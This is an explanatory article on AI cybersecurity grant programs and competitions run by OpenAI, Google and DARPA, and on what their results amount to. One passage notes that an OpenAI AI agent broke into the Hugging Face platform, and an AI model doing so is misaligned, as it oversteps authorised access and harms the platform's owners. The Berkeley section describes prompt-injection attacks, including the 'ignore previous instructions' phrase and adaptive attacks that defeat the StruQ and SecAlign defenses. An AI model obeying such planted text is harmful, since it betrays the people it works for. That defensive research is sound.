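# AI cybersecurity grant programs and defensive-security competitions

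## The three programs, and what counts as a deployed tool

In AI cybersecurity grant programs and defensive-security competitions, a company or government agency pays outsiders to apply artificial intelligence to protecting computer systems. Three sponsors each ran one between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave small grants; Google released a tool and supported researchers and startups; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held a two-year prize contest. All three promised better tools for defenders. It takes some work to find out whether people now use the results or whether the programs mainly produced demonstrations and publicity, because a sponsor can truthfully call a tool "available" when nobody runs it.

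### Who paid, and for what

OpenAI's program started as the smallest. In 2023 the company set aside $1 million for defensive security projects, to be given out in units of $10,000 as cash or model credits (prepaid use of its AI models). Two years later it had read more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI has since expanded the program. It promised $10 million, all in credits, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients.

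Google announced its AI Cyber Defense Initiative in February 2024, just before the Munich Security Conference. In *How AI can strengthen digital security*, Google vice presidents Venables and Hansen (2024) listed the free release of Magika, a tool that identifies file types; $2 million in research grants and partnerships; and support for 17 startups from Britain, the United States and the European Union. They also listed more than $5 billion of spending on European data centers between 2019 and 2024, so the initiative included a good deal that had little to do with new defensive tools.

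DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was by far the largest of the three. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, software that finds flaws in programs, proves that they are real and repairs them without human help. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) put the prizes at almost $20 million; a year later DARPA (2024) gave the total as $29.5 million. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, committed $20 million toward the prizes and toward bringing the systems into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the 42 competing teams advanced from the August 2024 semifinal to the final a year later. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models for the final, each donating $350,000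 in credits, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

### Flaws, patches and the people who accept them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owners did not intend, such as handing over stored passwords. A patch is a code change that should remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and avoiding breakage is often the hard part. A stricter check on incoming data can reject input that the program used to accept, and a repair to memory handling can alter the program's timing (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026).

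Most software is open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change its code. DARPA (2023), citing the Linux Foundation, reported that open-source code is in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, from phones to electrical grids. Each project has maintainers, who look after it and decide which changes to accept. Many are volunteers, and some projects have only a few maintainers. A patch becomes a merged fix when maintainers accept it into the project's own code. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, explains that companies that built the old version into their products are not protected until they find their affected systems, test the new version and install it.

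Automatic bug-finding is older than language models. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and records which ones make it crash or misbehave. For a large program, a programmer first writes a harness, a small program that feeds the inputs into one part of it, such as the routine that reads image files. The fuzzer doesn't test code that no harness reaches. Zhang and colleagues counted the harnesses for projects in DARPA's final and found 55 for nDPI, which analyzes network traffic, and one for dav1d, a video decoder.

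Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects that uses standard build files. By August 2023 it had helped find and fix more than 10,000 flaws across 1,000 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Anyone offering an AI tool for finding flaws therefore competes with a free service that already works. DARPA's organizers based the test material for their final on OSS-Fuzz.

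Fuzzers miss whole classes of flaw because they look for crashes. They don't detect, for example, that a web application checks who a user is but not what that user may do. Catching a missing permission check requires working out what the code was supposed to do, which language models can at least attempt. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Help Net Security that only 8% of the 14,090 vulnerabilities its AI system had found in two months were of kinds that suit fuzzing. The company has not named any affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

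### The defender's disadvantage

OpenAI and Google justified their programs with an old complaint among security staff that a defender has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. OpenAI quoted this as a well-worn axiom. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), the policy paper behind the company's initiative, concedes that such sayings oversimplify, but gives three reasons for the imbalance. Most organizations have no IT staff or security specialists. A defender has to prepare for dozens of kinds of attack, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one target and wait for a mistake. And whoever discovers an unknown flaw can keep it secret and exploit it, sometimes for years. In SC Magazine's *DARPA sponsors competition for AI innovation and cybersecurity*, Perri Adams, DARPA's first manager for the contest, similarly described a race between offense and defense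 in which AI might keep the defense a step ahead.

The hope was that AI would help with each of these imbalances. Software that reads code continuously could find flaws before attackers do, and an automated expert could serve the small firm that will never hire a human one. Google also argues that giving expertise to everybody should raise the defense more than the offense, because every attacker already has some skill, while tens of thousands of small organizations have next to none. That may well hold on average, but attackers can pick the least protected targets, as Google acknowledges in the same paper, so the average matters less than who remains poorly protected. Some of the paper's strongest evidence also comes from inside Google, where the company's Gemini model fixed 15% of the bugs found by one family of testing tools, hundreds in all. A company that owns the code can install such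 repairs itself, but a volunteer project can't install them on its users' machines.

The weak point in the reasoning is that attackers can use the same models, as Google admitted in its paper. OpenAI refused to fund offensive projects but later conceded that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone repairing a program or someone preparing to break into it. The day before Google's announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported that state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using ChatGPT to debug code and look up known vulnerabilities, as VentureBeat noted at the time. OpenAI judged then that its models gave these groups only limited, incremental help.

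By mid-2026 that judgment no longer described the best models. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* describes company results in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, turned recently disclosed flaws in the Firefox browser and the Windows kernel into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Once a patch is out, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and narrow the search to a few lines. Palo Alto Networks told Help Net Security that organizations take 55 days on average to install a conventional patch. AI that finds more flaws therefore helps defenders only where organizations install the patches quickly, and elsewhere it gives attackers more flaws to exploit.

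### Paying for a proposal, paying for a result

OpenAI and DARPA also spent their money on different terms. OpenAI awards grants based on proposals. Its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asks who will do the work, what method they will use, how they will share the results and what they could accomplish at different funding levels. The company decides before there are any results, and the money is spent even if the idea fails. This suits exploratory research and people who cannot afford to work unpaid, but it gives the sponsor no built-in test of what it funded.

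A prize pays for a result, so the sponsor avoids paying for failures. The top three teams in DARPA's final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for their scores, while teams on the contest's Open Track had to cover their own costs until the first prizes. However, the sponsor gets the results that the scoring rules reward, which may not be what a maintainer wants.

DARPA mixed the two methods by also planning a Funded Track, which would fund up to seven small businesses based on written proposals. To accept prizes and compete in the final, teams had to agree to publish their systems under an open-source license. After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that build their technology into real infrastructure software. OpenAI's terms were less strict. It said applicants should intend their work for public benefit, and it gave priority to those with a clear plan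 for sharing it.

### From announcement to reduced harm

"Deployed" can describe anything from a file on a website to a program that thousands of people depend on. These cases fall into six stages, ordered roughly by how strongly each one demonstrates deployment.

1. Announced. The sponsor has said that money or a tool will come. When OpenAI promised its $10 million in credits in February 2026, there was nothing yet to judge except the promise.
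2. Demonstrated under test conditions. In DARPA's 2025 final the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in copies of real software, and patched 43 of them, by DARPA's count.
3. Released for others to use. All seven finalist systems are now open source, as DARPA confirms. "Those tools are yours to use," the program's manager, Andrew Carney, told the conference audience, in Cybersecurity Dive's report. He was describing permission, and nobody had yet taken it up.
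4. Used by its own maker. One finalist team has since run its system on 26 open-source projects. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* reports 62 vulnerabilities found, 43 that maintainers confirmed and 36 with a patch in the project's own code.
5. Used by outsiders. OSS-Fuzz passes this test, since its users include a thousand or so open-source projects and not just the company that built it.
6. Shown to have reduced harm. After Google put RETVec, a small text-processing model, into Gmail, spam detection improved by 38% over the baseline and false alarms fell by more than 19%. These are the company's own figures, and RETVec predates its 2024 initiative. They do measure an effect on users, however, which few security tools can offer. For a tool that finds vulnerabilities, the equivalent would be fewer successful break-ins, and an attack that never happened leaves no record.

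Tools do not always go through these stages in order. Google was already using Magika in Gmail and Drive when it released the tool to the public.

The fourth example also contains two different kinds of result. The 36 patches improved the projects that accepted them, and they would remain if the FuzzingBrain team deleted its system tomorrow. They don't show whether anyone outside the team runs FuzzingBrain. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, now hosts the project, but hosting a project doesn't give it users. Conversely, a maintainer might run a new scanner every night for a year and never merge a fix because of it.

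Sponsors tend to publish figures that don't show whether a tool has been deployed. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* presented more than 600 applications as a sign of the program's need and impact, but an application shows only that someone wanted money or credits. Download counts are also weak evidence, because they include repeated downloads by automated builds and downloads by people who try the tool once and never use it again.

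Counts of bugs found may be less solid than they look. The largest recent count comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which is outside the three programs and gives security researchers access to the company's models. By November 2026 the project claimed 37,966 vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 5,276 valid and distinct ones in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 had a public fix. That is about 0.6% of the claimed total, or 4% of the valid entries. Part of the gap between claimed and fixed vulnerabilities consists of findings that Anthropic had not yet checked or sent to anyone. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he had received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

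The same difficulty arose on a smaller scale in DARPA's contest. Engineers reproduced all 27 candidate bugs that the systems had found in real software. But Woeste reports that some were not security problems by the projects' standards, later code changes had already removed others, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one.

Merged fixes are a better measure, although the count can mislead in both directions. Of the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by an earlier date in 2026, about 6% had been patched in the project's code. The security firm Tuskira, whose analysis Help Net Security summarizes, treats this figure as a minimum because some maintainers fix flaws without saying so. Tuskira also estimates that companies using the software install a fix three to five months after the maintainers receive a private report.

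## OpenAI's grants and what the funded projects produced

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 to help defenders benefit first from the newest AI, find better ways to measure what AI models can do in security work, and make public discussion of both more informed. It suggested 16 kinds of project, from sorting security alerts automatically to moving old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Nearly all would use AI to protect ordinary computer systems. The company said it would strongly favor practical tools, methods and processes, and would not consider offensive projects "at this time."

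### What applicants agreed to

The program had no deadline, and OpenAI read proposals as they arrived. Under its *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), OpenAI could accept or reject any proposal at its sole discretion. Applicants had to disclose earlier research and other funding connected with their project, but they kept the intellectual property in their proposals. Winners could spend the grant only on the work OpenAI had approved. Those who received model credits could not sell them, pass them on or exchange them for cash, so credits helped only projects that used OpenAI's models.

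The terms don't require participants to report results, publish anything or keep software working after the funding ends. To meet the call's public-benefit condition, applicants only had to intend a public benefit, and such an intention is hard to enforce. In return for the funding, OpenAI got the right to use each participant's name, project title, website and a short project description in its promotional materials.

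By March 2025 OpenAI had accepted 28 of more than a thousand applications, or less than 3%. If the 28 projects shared the whole $1 million equally, each received about $35,700, or between three and four of the $10,000 units. If each received only one unit, OpenAI spent $280,000, and most of the fund was unspent almost two years after the launch. The company has not said which estimate is closer.

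OpenAI's announcements name eight of the 28 projects, all in June 2024. They don't give the amount of any grant, the split between cash and credits, or an evaluation of any finished project. The low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that selection was strict, because a fund open to anyone with an idea about ChatGPT probably attracted many weak proposals. OpenAI has not described how it scored the proposals or who read them.

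### Eight named projects

Despite the preference for practical tools, five of the eight grantees that OpenAI named were university research groups, two were companies, and one was an individual who trains investigators.

The clearest result came from David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense against instructions that outsiders slip into the text a language model reads. The team also released its code.

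| Grantee | Project, as OpenAI described it | Paper, code or product | Upkeep and outside use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner's laboratory, UC Berkeley | Defending language models against planted instructions | StruQ, a paper with public code; it thanks OpenAI among nine funders | Other researchers have tested the defense; upkeep not traced |
| CoGuard | Using AI to find unsafe software settings | Not traced | Not traced |
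| Mithril Security | Running AI models so that even the provider's administrators cannot see users' data | Proof of concept, with public code and a white paper | Not traced |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | Teaching investigators, journalists and students to use language models | Workshop and free starter kit | Not traced |
| Breuer's laboratory, Dartmouth | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data | Not traced | Not traced |
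| Boston University | Improving language models at finding and fixing flaws in code | Not traced | Not traced |
| UC Santa Cruz | Building AI agents that respond to network intruders | Not traced | Not traced |
| MIT's computer science laboratory | Automating simulated attacks and hacking exercises | Not traced | Not traced |

Where the table has "not traced," papers, code or users may well exist, and so may an acknowledgment of OpenAI's money.

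By OpenAI's account, Mithril Security had come closest to a usable tool. Companies that send confidential text to an AI provider normally have to trust the provider's staff. Mithril's design runs the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, and uses a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can attest to which software a machine is running. OpenAI called it a proof of concept, but anyone could download the code.

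Bernadett-Shapiro's grant paid for a workshop on open-source intelligence, or investigation with publicly available information. He gave particular attention to investigators of international atrocity crimes and to intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University. Judging the results would require asking the investigators whether they still use what they learned, because merged fixes and download counts don't measure teaching.

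CoGuard, the other company, works on misconfiguration, a common cause of break-ins in which someone has set up sound software unsafely. Existing checkers apply fixed rules that people must update, and CoGuard proposed using AI to help with both the checking and the updating. Adam Breuer's group at Dartmouth was looking for ways to defend against the theft of training data without making a model less accurate or slower to train, as the usual defenses do. At Santa Cruz, Alvaro Cardenas's group planned to compare language models with agents that learn by trial and error, then test whether the two work better together.

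MIT's project was close to the boundary OpenAI drew in its call. The MIT researchers worked on automating red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, and on AI agents for capture-the-flag contests, where players look for flaws in a controlled environment. Software that does this well would also help a real attacker, but OpenAI evidently counted the work as defensive because of its purpose.

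Three of the eight projects, at Berkeley, Mithril and Dartmouth, protect AI models and the people who use them. That is narrower than OpenAI's announced goal of helping defenders everywhere through AI. As a seller of models, OpenAI also faces the same problem itself.

### Berkeley's defense against planted instructions

Many applications now pass text from strangers to a language model. An employer's software might send each resume to a model with an instruction to rate the applicant from 1 to 10. The model receives the instruction and the resume as one block of text, so an applicant can add a line in tiny print telling the model to ignore everything before it and print 10, and the model may do so. This attack is called prompt injection, and OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, lists it as the top risk to applications that use language models.

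Chen and colleagues compare it to a flaw in early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2600 Hz tone into a payphone could make free calls. Telephone companies fixed this by giving control signals a separate channel. StruQ, short for structured queries, applies the same idea to language models.

The first part of StruQ is a conventional program that receives the developer's instruction and the outside text separately. It puts them into a fixed template and marks the start of each with reserved symbols that never appear in ordinary text. It also deletes any copies of these symbols from the outside text so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. It repeats this until none remain, since deleting one copy could join the fragments around it into another.

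The second part is training, because the symbols only work if the model has learned what they mean. Chen and colleagues started with models that could only continue a text and trained them on ordinary examples of an instruction, some data and a good answer. They left at least half of the examples unchanged. In the rest, they planted a second instruction at the end of the data, either on its own or after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. The correct answer always followed only the developer's instruction. The planted instructions came from other examples in the same collection, so nobody had to write attacks by hand.

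The researchers tested the defense on two small open models, Llama and Mistral, with about seven billion parameters each. They attacked 208 examples by adding an instruction to print "Hacked!" and counted how often the model followed it.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions," then the order | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
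| Fake answer with the correct boundary marks, then the order | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| A second AI model rewrites the order until it works | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| A search algorithm adds a string of nonsense that makes the model obey | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ. With a simpler defense, a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, the fake-answer attack still succeeded 83% of the time on Llama. StruQ had little effect on answer quality. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older reference model, it preferred Llama's 67.2% of the time before StruQ training and 67.6% after. For Mistral, the rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

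StruQ is weakest against the attacks in the last two rows. They need more than 100 times as much computing as the handwritten attacks, and the search algorithm also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which attackers often don't have. But the search algorithm still succeeded more than half the time, and Chen and colleagues say StruQ is not fully secure. StruQ also doesn't suit chatbots, because users are unlikely to label which of their sentences are instructions and which are data.

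In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) at Berkeley and Meta identified a reason for the weakness. StruQ's training minimizes −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is an input that contains an attack, *y* is the right answer and *p* is the probability that the model gives it. This makes the right answer more likely but does little to make the wrong one less likely, because the added probability can come from the enormous number of other texts a model can produce. SecAlign trains the model on both answers to widen the gap between their probabilities. On a later version of Mistral, the strongest attacks they tried succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ and 1% against SecAlign. On a later version of Llama, the rates were 45% and 8%.

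Other researchers then designed attacks specifically against these defenses. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, an adapted version of the search attack scored about 0.20 higher against both defenses than the standard version, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) reached success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign when they had full access to the model. Full access is a realistic assumption for an open model, which attackers can download and study, but much less realistic for one that a company keeps on its own servers. The near-zero success rates in the original experiments describe the attacks that the designers tried and don't guarantee protection against better ones.

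StruQ is a research result with a known limit, and other researchers have taken it seriously enough to try to break it. Those attempts are a kind of outside use, but they differ from a company running StruQ to protect its customers.

The closest thing to deployment came from OpenAI itself. Several months after the first version of the StruQ paper, OpenAI researchers published the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, and the company built it into GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues call it a generalization of StruQ, though they don't claim that OpenAI took the idea from them. OpenAI did say in 2024 that it was working with Wagner's group to make its models more trustworthy. The SecAlign team says it used an improved version of its method to build an open model with 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the models in the StruQ experiments.

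It is hard to tell how much of this work OpenAI's grant paid for. The StruQ paper lists OpenAI along with eight other funders, including the National Science Foundation, Google, IBM and the Department of Homeland Security, and doesn't name the grant program. The SecAlign paper's acknowledgments list Meta's research partnership with Berkeley and several of the earlier funders, but not OpenAI. OpenAI's grant may have helped start research that others then funded, but the acknowledgments are equally consistent with a productive laboratory that would have done the work anyway.

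### From small experiments to established firms

By June 2024, OpenAI had also given free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to "many in the cybersecurity community," and it planned to add the Team and Enterprise versions, starting with the Research and Education Network for Uganda. According to OpenAI, security staff use ChatGPT to put technical jargon and log entries into plain language, write small programs that analyze evidence, and summarize incidents when time is short. These everyday uses are believable, and the accounts may have helped more people than any of the research grants, but OpenAI has not published the number of accounts or any measure of what people did with them.

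In March 2025 OpenAI widened the program. The new priorities included patching software, detecting and responding to advanced attackers, and connecting AI reliably to existing security tools. They also included protecting AI systems themselves, by keeping private training data from leaking out of models and making AI agents harder to attack. The 16 suggestions from 2023 hadn't included prompt injection or the protection of training data, although the Berkeley and Dartmouth grants had since dealt with them. OpenAI also introduced microgrants, small amounts of model credits for researchers to try out ideas quickly. It didn't disclose the amounts or name any recipients.

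A microgrant like this suits early work and is unlikely to produce a finished tool. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can sort security alerts has to pay for each query, and a few hundred failed queries may be enough to show that the idea is bad.

In February 2026, OpenAI promised $10 million in credits, ten times the original fund, alongside a new system for giving vetted security workers access to its more capable models. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a grant directory entry, reproduces a notice also dated February 2026 in which OpenAI says it is turning the program toward "large-scale deployment of our models." OpenAI asked for teams with a proven record of finding and repairing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which rules out most students and newcomers.

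OpenAI named the first four recipients in April 2026 without saying how much each would receive. Two of them, Socket and Semgrep, sell tools that check the outside code companies build into their products. The other two, Calif and Trail of Bits, employ specialists who look for vulnerabilities.

Two of them published their own accounts within a day, both describing what the companies could already do. Socket examines new packages in public software registries for hidden malicious code. In *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a post on the company's blog, Gooding (2026) writes that its system identified a malicious package in the attack on Axios, a widely used code library, within six minutes of publication. She adds that Socket had been investing in this approach before OpenAI's programs existed. Semgrep (2026) claims that users agree 95% of the time with its tool's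 decisions about which warnings matter, across more than six million findings. These figures may be accurate, but the credits came too late to have affected them.

Trail of Bits offers better evidence of repairs. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches merged. The first participants included curl, Python and the Go programming language, which a great deal of other software depends on. The engineers also set up a collection of fuzzing tests in less than a day, work that Trail of Bits estimates would normally have taken at least several weeks.

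These fixes were merged into important software, so they matter more than anything else OpenAI has announced in connection with its grant recipients. But there are two reasons not to credit the grant program for them. OpenAI doesn't say that the grant's credits paid for the work, which belongs to a separate partnership under its Daybreak security initiative. And the work required more than credits: Trail of Bits committed its whole security research staff to the first round, and its engineers checked every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because the models also produced many false alarms. A volunteer project given the same credits but no engineers would have had to do that checking itself.

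### Research money or goodwill

One argument for small grants is their low cost. OpenAI's entire 2023 fund was smaller than the $1.5 million that DARPA later paid the third-placed team in its final, so the program would need only a few useful results to justify itself. Small sums can also support substantial work in this field when a university already pays the salaries. Chen and colleagues adapted two existing language models instead of training a new one, which would have cost millions of dollars, and published a method that others could improve or attack. Because OpenAI asked for no reports or rights to the results, its grantees could spend their time on the research.

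It is also easy to argue that OpenAI mostly bought goodwill. Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported the launch largely in the company's own words, before OpenAI had announced any grants. A year later, the company itself chose which projects to present. Giving credits is also convenient for OpenAI, because it pays only to run its models, presumably less than the listed price, and the recipients build their work around its products.

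OpenAI has since made much larger offers on similar terms. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations such as water utilities and community banks, which the company wants them to use within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The timing also invites suspicion, because CNA's *OpenAI commits $1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* links the announcement to OpenAI's preparations to go public and to the criticism it faced after one of its AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. The announcement is evidence of the company's habits, but it doesn't mention the grant program and so isn't evidence about the 28 projects.

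A company can have both motives, and it can pay for good research because it wants to look responsible. It is harder to tell whether the money changed what people did. For the grants of 2023 to 2025, the Berkeley work makes it plausible that the money acted as seed funding, but that was only one of 28 projects, and it had nine funders. The 2026 credits were not seed funding. They went to established firms, at least one of which was already doing the same work with its own money, so the credits mainly let them do more of it. The credits could be very valuable if the firms use them to repair open-source software, but of little value if they only lower the cost of running products the firms already sell.

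OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about its grants and their results by publishing the names of the 28 grantees, the amounts and a brief note on each project's outcome. Its terms allow it to name every grantee.

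## Google's file-identification tool, research grants and startup cohort

Most of Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative extended the company's existing work. Venables and Snyder (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, counted five announcements, including an expansion of Google's cybersecurity seminars for students. The initiative's white paper also included requests to governments.

| Part | Before February 2024 | New in February 2024 |
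|---|---|---|
| Magika | Already running in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing | Free public release of the program and its model |
| Research money | $12 million promised to New York's research system in 2023 | $2 million for grants and partnerships |
| Startups | A first group of 15; applications for the second closed in November 2023 | The names of the 17 chosen, and the start of their training |
| Student seminars | Launched in fall 2023 | Extension to all of Europe |
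| European data centers | Spending since 2019 | An updated total of more than $5 billion |
| Policy | Earlier Google papers on AI | Requests specific to cybersecurity |

Even the extension of the seminars was only partly new. In November 2023 Google had already promised $10 million to train students across Europe and expected to enroll more than 1,600 at first, according to *Google pledges $10 million to train cyber security students across Europe* (Hill, 2023). Google later chose more than 20 universities and expanded the program beyond Europe, according to its announcement, *$15 million to support hands-on cybersecurity education*.

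The white paper also relied on work that predated the initiative. Google illustrated its case with a flaw that made an open-source library crash on a single blank character. Fuzzing tests written by Google's Gemini model found the flaw, and a Google engineer reported it in November 2023.

### How Magika recognizes a file

A file's name usually ends in an extension such as .pdf, but anyone can change it. A mail provider that bans programs as attachments therefore has to check the file's contents. It also needs the true type to choose a malware scanner, because specialized scanners for Office documents or scripts take too many resources to run on every file. A mislabeled file may never reach the scanner that would have caught it. Magika, Google's file-identification tool, identifies a file's type but doesn't judge whether the file is harmful, although SecurityWeek's *New Google Initiative to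 Foster AI in Cybersecurity* called it a tool for malware detection.

The standard older tool is the Unix command `file`, which is more than five decades old and uses handwritten rules. The rules work well for formats that begin with fixed bytes, such as Windows programs, which begin with the letters MZ. Source code has no such marker, so the rules look for typical phrases, and small changes to the code can defeat them. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) show a line of JavaScript that `file` recognized only after they removed the spaces around an equals sign.

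Magika uses a small neural network instead. In the first version, the program strips blank space from both ends of the file and takes 512 bytes from the beginning, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, adding filler if the file is too short. The network turns each byte into 128 numbers and groups the bytes in fours. Two layers of 256 units process the groups, a pooling step keeps the strongest signals, and the last layer gives a probability for each of 113 file types. Because Magika examines the same number of bytes whatever the file's length, large files take about as long as small ones.

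The network needs no graphics card to run, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, took up only 1 MB. Fratantonio and colleagues trained it on 24 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub and from VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. Training took just under a week on one consumer graphics card.

Because the most probable type can be wrong, Magika reports a specific file type only if its probability reaches a cutoff. Otherwise, it reports only generic text or an unknown binary file, though users who prefer a guess can switch to a mode that always gives one. The designers set a separate cutoff for each type because 0.80 was good enough for web pages but gave poor results for PDFs. For each type, they chose the cutoff that found the most files while keeping 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 files given that label belong to the type.

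### Accuracy, and the 30% and 95% claims

Fratantonio and colleagues compared Magika with older tools on 1.2 million files that they had kept out of its training. They scored each tool by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of files of a type that the tool finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated this for each type and averaged the results. The table gives each tool's average over the types it recognizes and over all 113 types, counting those it never recognizes as zero. The times are for many files in one batch on one processor.

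| Tool | Types recognized | F1, recognized types | F1, all types | Milliseconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 97 | 84% | 72% | 0.75 |
| `file`, with standardized labels | 91 | 88% | 70% | 0.67 |
| exiftool | 52 | 87% | 39% | 6.36 |
| trid | 91 | 87% | 70% | 51.57 |
| guesslang (program code and other text only) | 29 | 77% | 19% | 307.66 |
| Magika | 113 | 99% | 99% | 5.77 |

Magika is the most accurate of these tools but not the fastest. `file` takes about an eighth as long to process files in bulk. The gap is wider for a single file, which takes `file` 5 milliseconds and Magika 87, because Magika first has to load its model.

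The improvement also varies by file type, which the average doesn't show. `file` and Magika both score 100% on PDFs and Windows programs. On PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, `file` scores 1% and Magika scores 99%. Magika's weakest results include plain text at 84% and Markdown, a simple document format, at 92%. Scripts can carry malicious commands, so identifying them more accurately helps security, but a mail service that receives mostly PDFs and photographs would benefit much less.

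Google gave different figures in its publicity. Venables and Hansen claimed "an overall 30% accuracy boost" and up to 95% higher precision on difficult types such as PowerShell, JavaScript and VBA, the language of Office macros. They compared Magika with "conventional file identification methods" but named neither the tools nor the test files. The release post *Magika* (2024), published the day before, reported an advantage of about 20% over other tools on a test of a million files. It also reported a 50% improvement over Google's handwritten rules on the files that pass through its services.

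The 30% figure most likely comes from a comparison across all file types. On all 113 types, Magika scores 27 points higher than the best older tool, but part of that gap comes from types the older tool never recognizes. On only the types each tool handles, the best older score is 88%, about 11 points below Magika's. The 95% figure probably comes from a single bad case, such as `file` on PowerShell. Guesslang, the only older tool in the test that uses machine learning, scored 91% on PowerShell, 8 points below Magika. The match to Google's claim is uncertain because these are F1 scores and the claim was about precision.

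### Deliberately altered files

The 99% score was measured on harmless files. When Fratantonio and colleagues collected samples from VirusTotal, they excluded every file that any antivirus program had flagged, because malicious files are more likely to be disguised as another type, which would have made the labels unreliable. This was a sensible way to build a clean test, but a mail filter most needs to recognize disguised files.

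The designers describe two ways of fooling Magika but did not test either. One uses a polyglot, a file that is valid in several formats at once, such as both a Python and a PHP program. Magika reports only one type, so a scanner chosen for that type may miss what the file does when another program opens it. In the other, an attacker makes small changes to a file until the network mislabels it, while the intended program still opens it normally. Fratantonio and colleagues expect this to be difficult to automate, but they concede that Magika would need significant work to resist it.

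The public release makes such attacks easier to prepare because anyone can run the model on their own computer and try thousands of altered files without alerting Google. In the first version, an attacker could also calculate exactly which 1,536 bytes the network would read. Keeping the model secret would have offered only weak protection, though, and handwritten rules are no safer when a few added spaces can defeat them.

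### Who runs Magika

Google's own services are by far the largest users of Magika. It labels hundreds of billions of files a week for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites and downloads. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that in Gmail it sends several million files a day to Office malware scanners that would otherwise not have scanned them. Google reported that 11% more files were reaching its AI document scanners and that the share of unidentified files had fallen to 3%. These figures measure how much Google scans. A count of the additional malicious files it caught would be a better measure of whether users are safer.

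Google's early statements about VirusTotal's use of Magika conflicted. Venables and Hansen wrote that the VirusTotal team already used Magika, while the release post had called the integration "upcoming." By September 2024, when Fratantonio and colleagues published their paper, VirusTotal was running Magika on every file it received.

The best-documented outside user is abuse.ch, a site where researchers share malware samples, which Google names on Magika's project page. Fratantonio and colleagues also say that developers approached them about adding Magika to systems such as AssemblyLine, the Canadian government's malware-analysis platform. They were discussing replacing guesslang with Magika in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, whose developers wanted the tool to distinguish similar languages such as C and C++. Google has since added that ability, but its project page doesn't list VS Code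 as a user.

Downloads of Magika's Python version averaged more than 3,000 a day in 2024. By November 2025, Google reported over a million downloads a month in *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025). Automated builds could account for much of that growth, but the increase still suggests that other software now depends on Magika.

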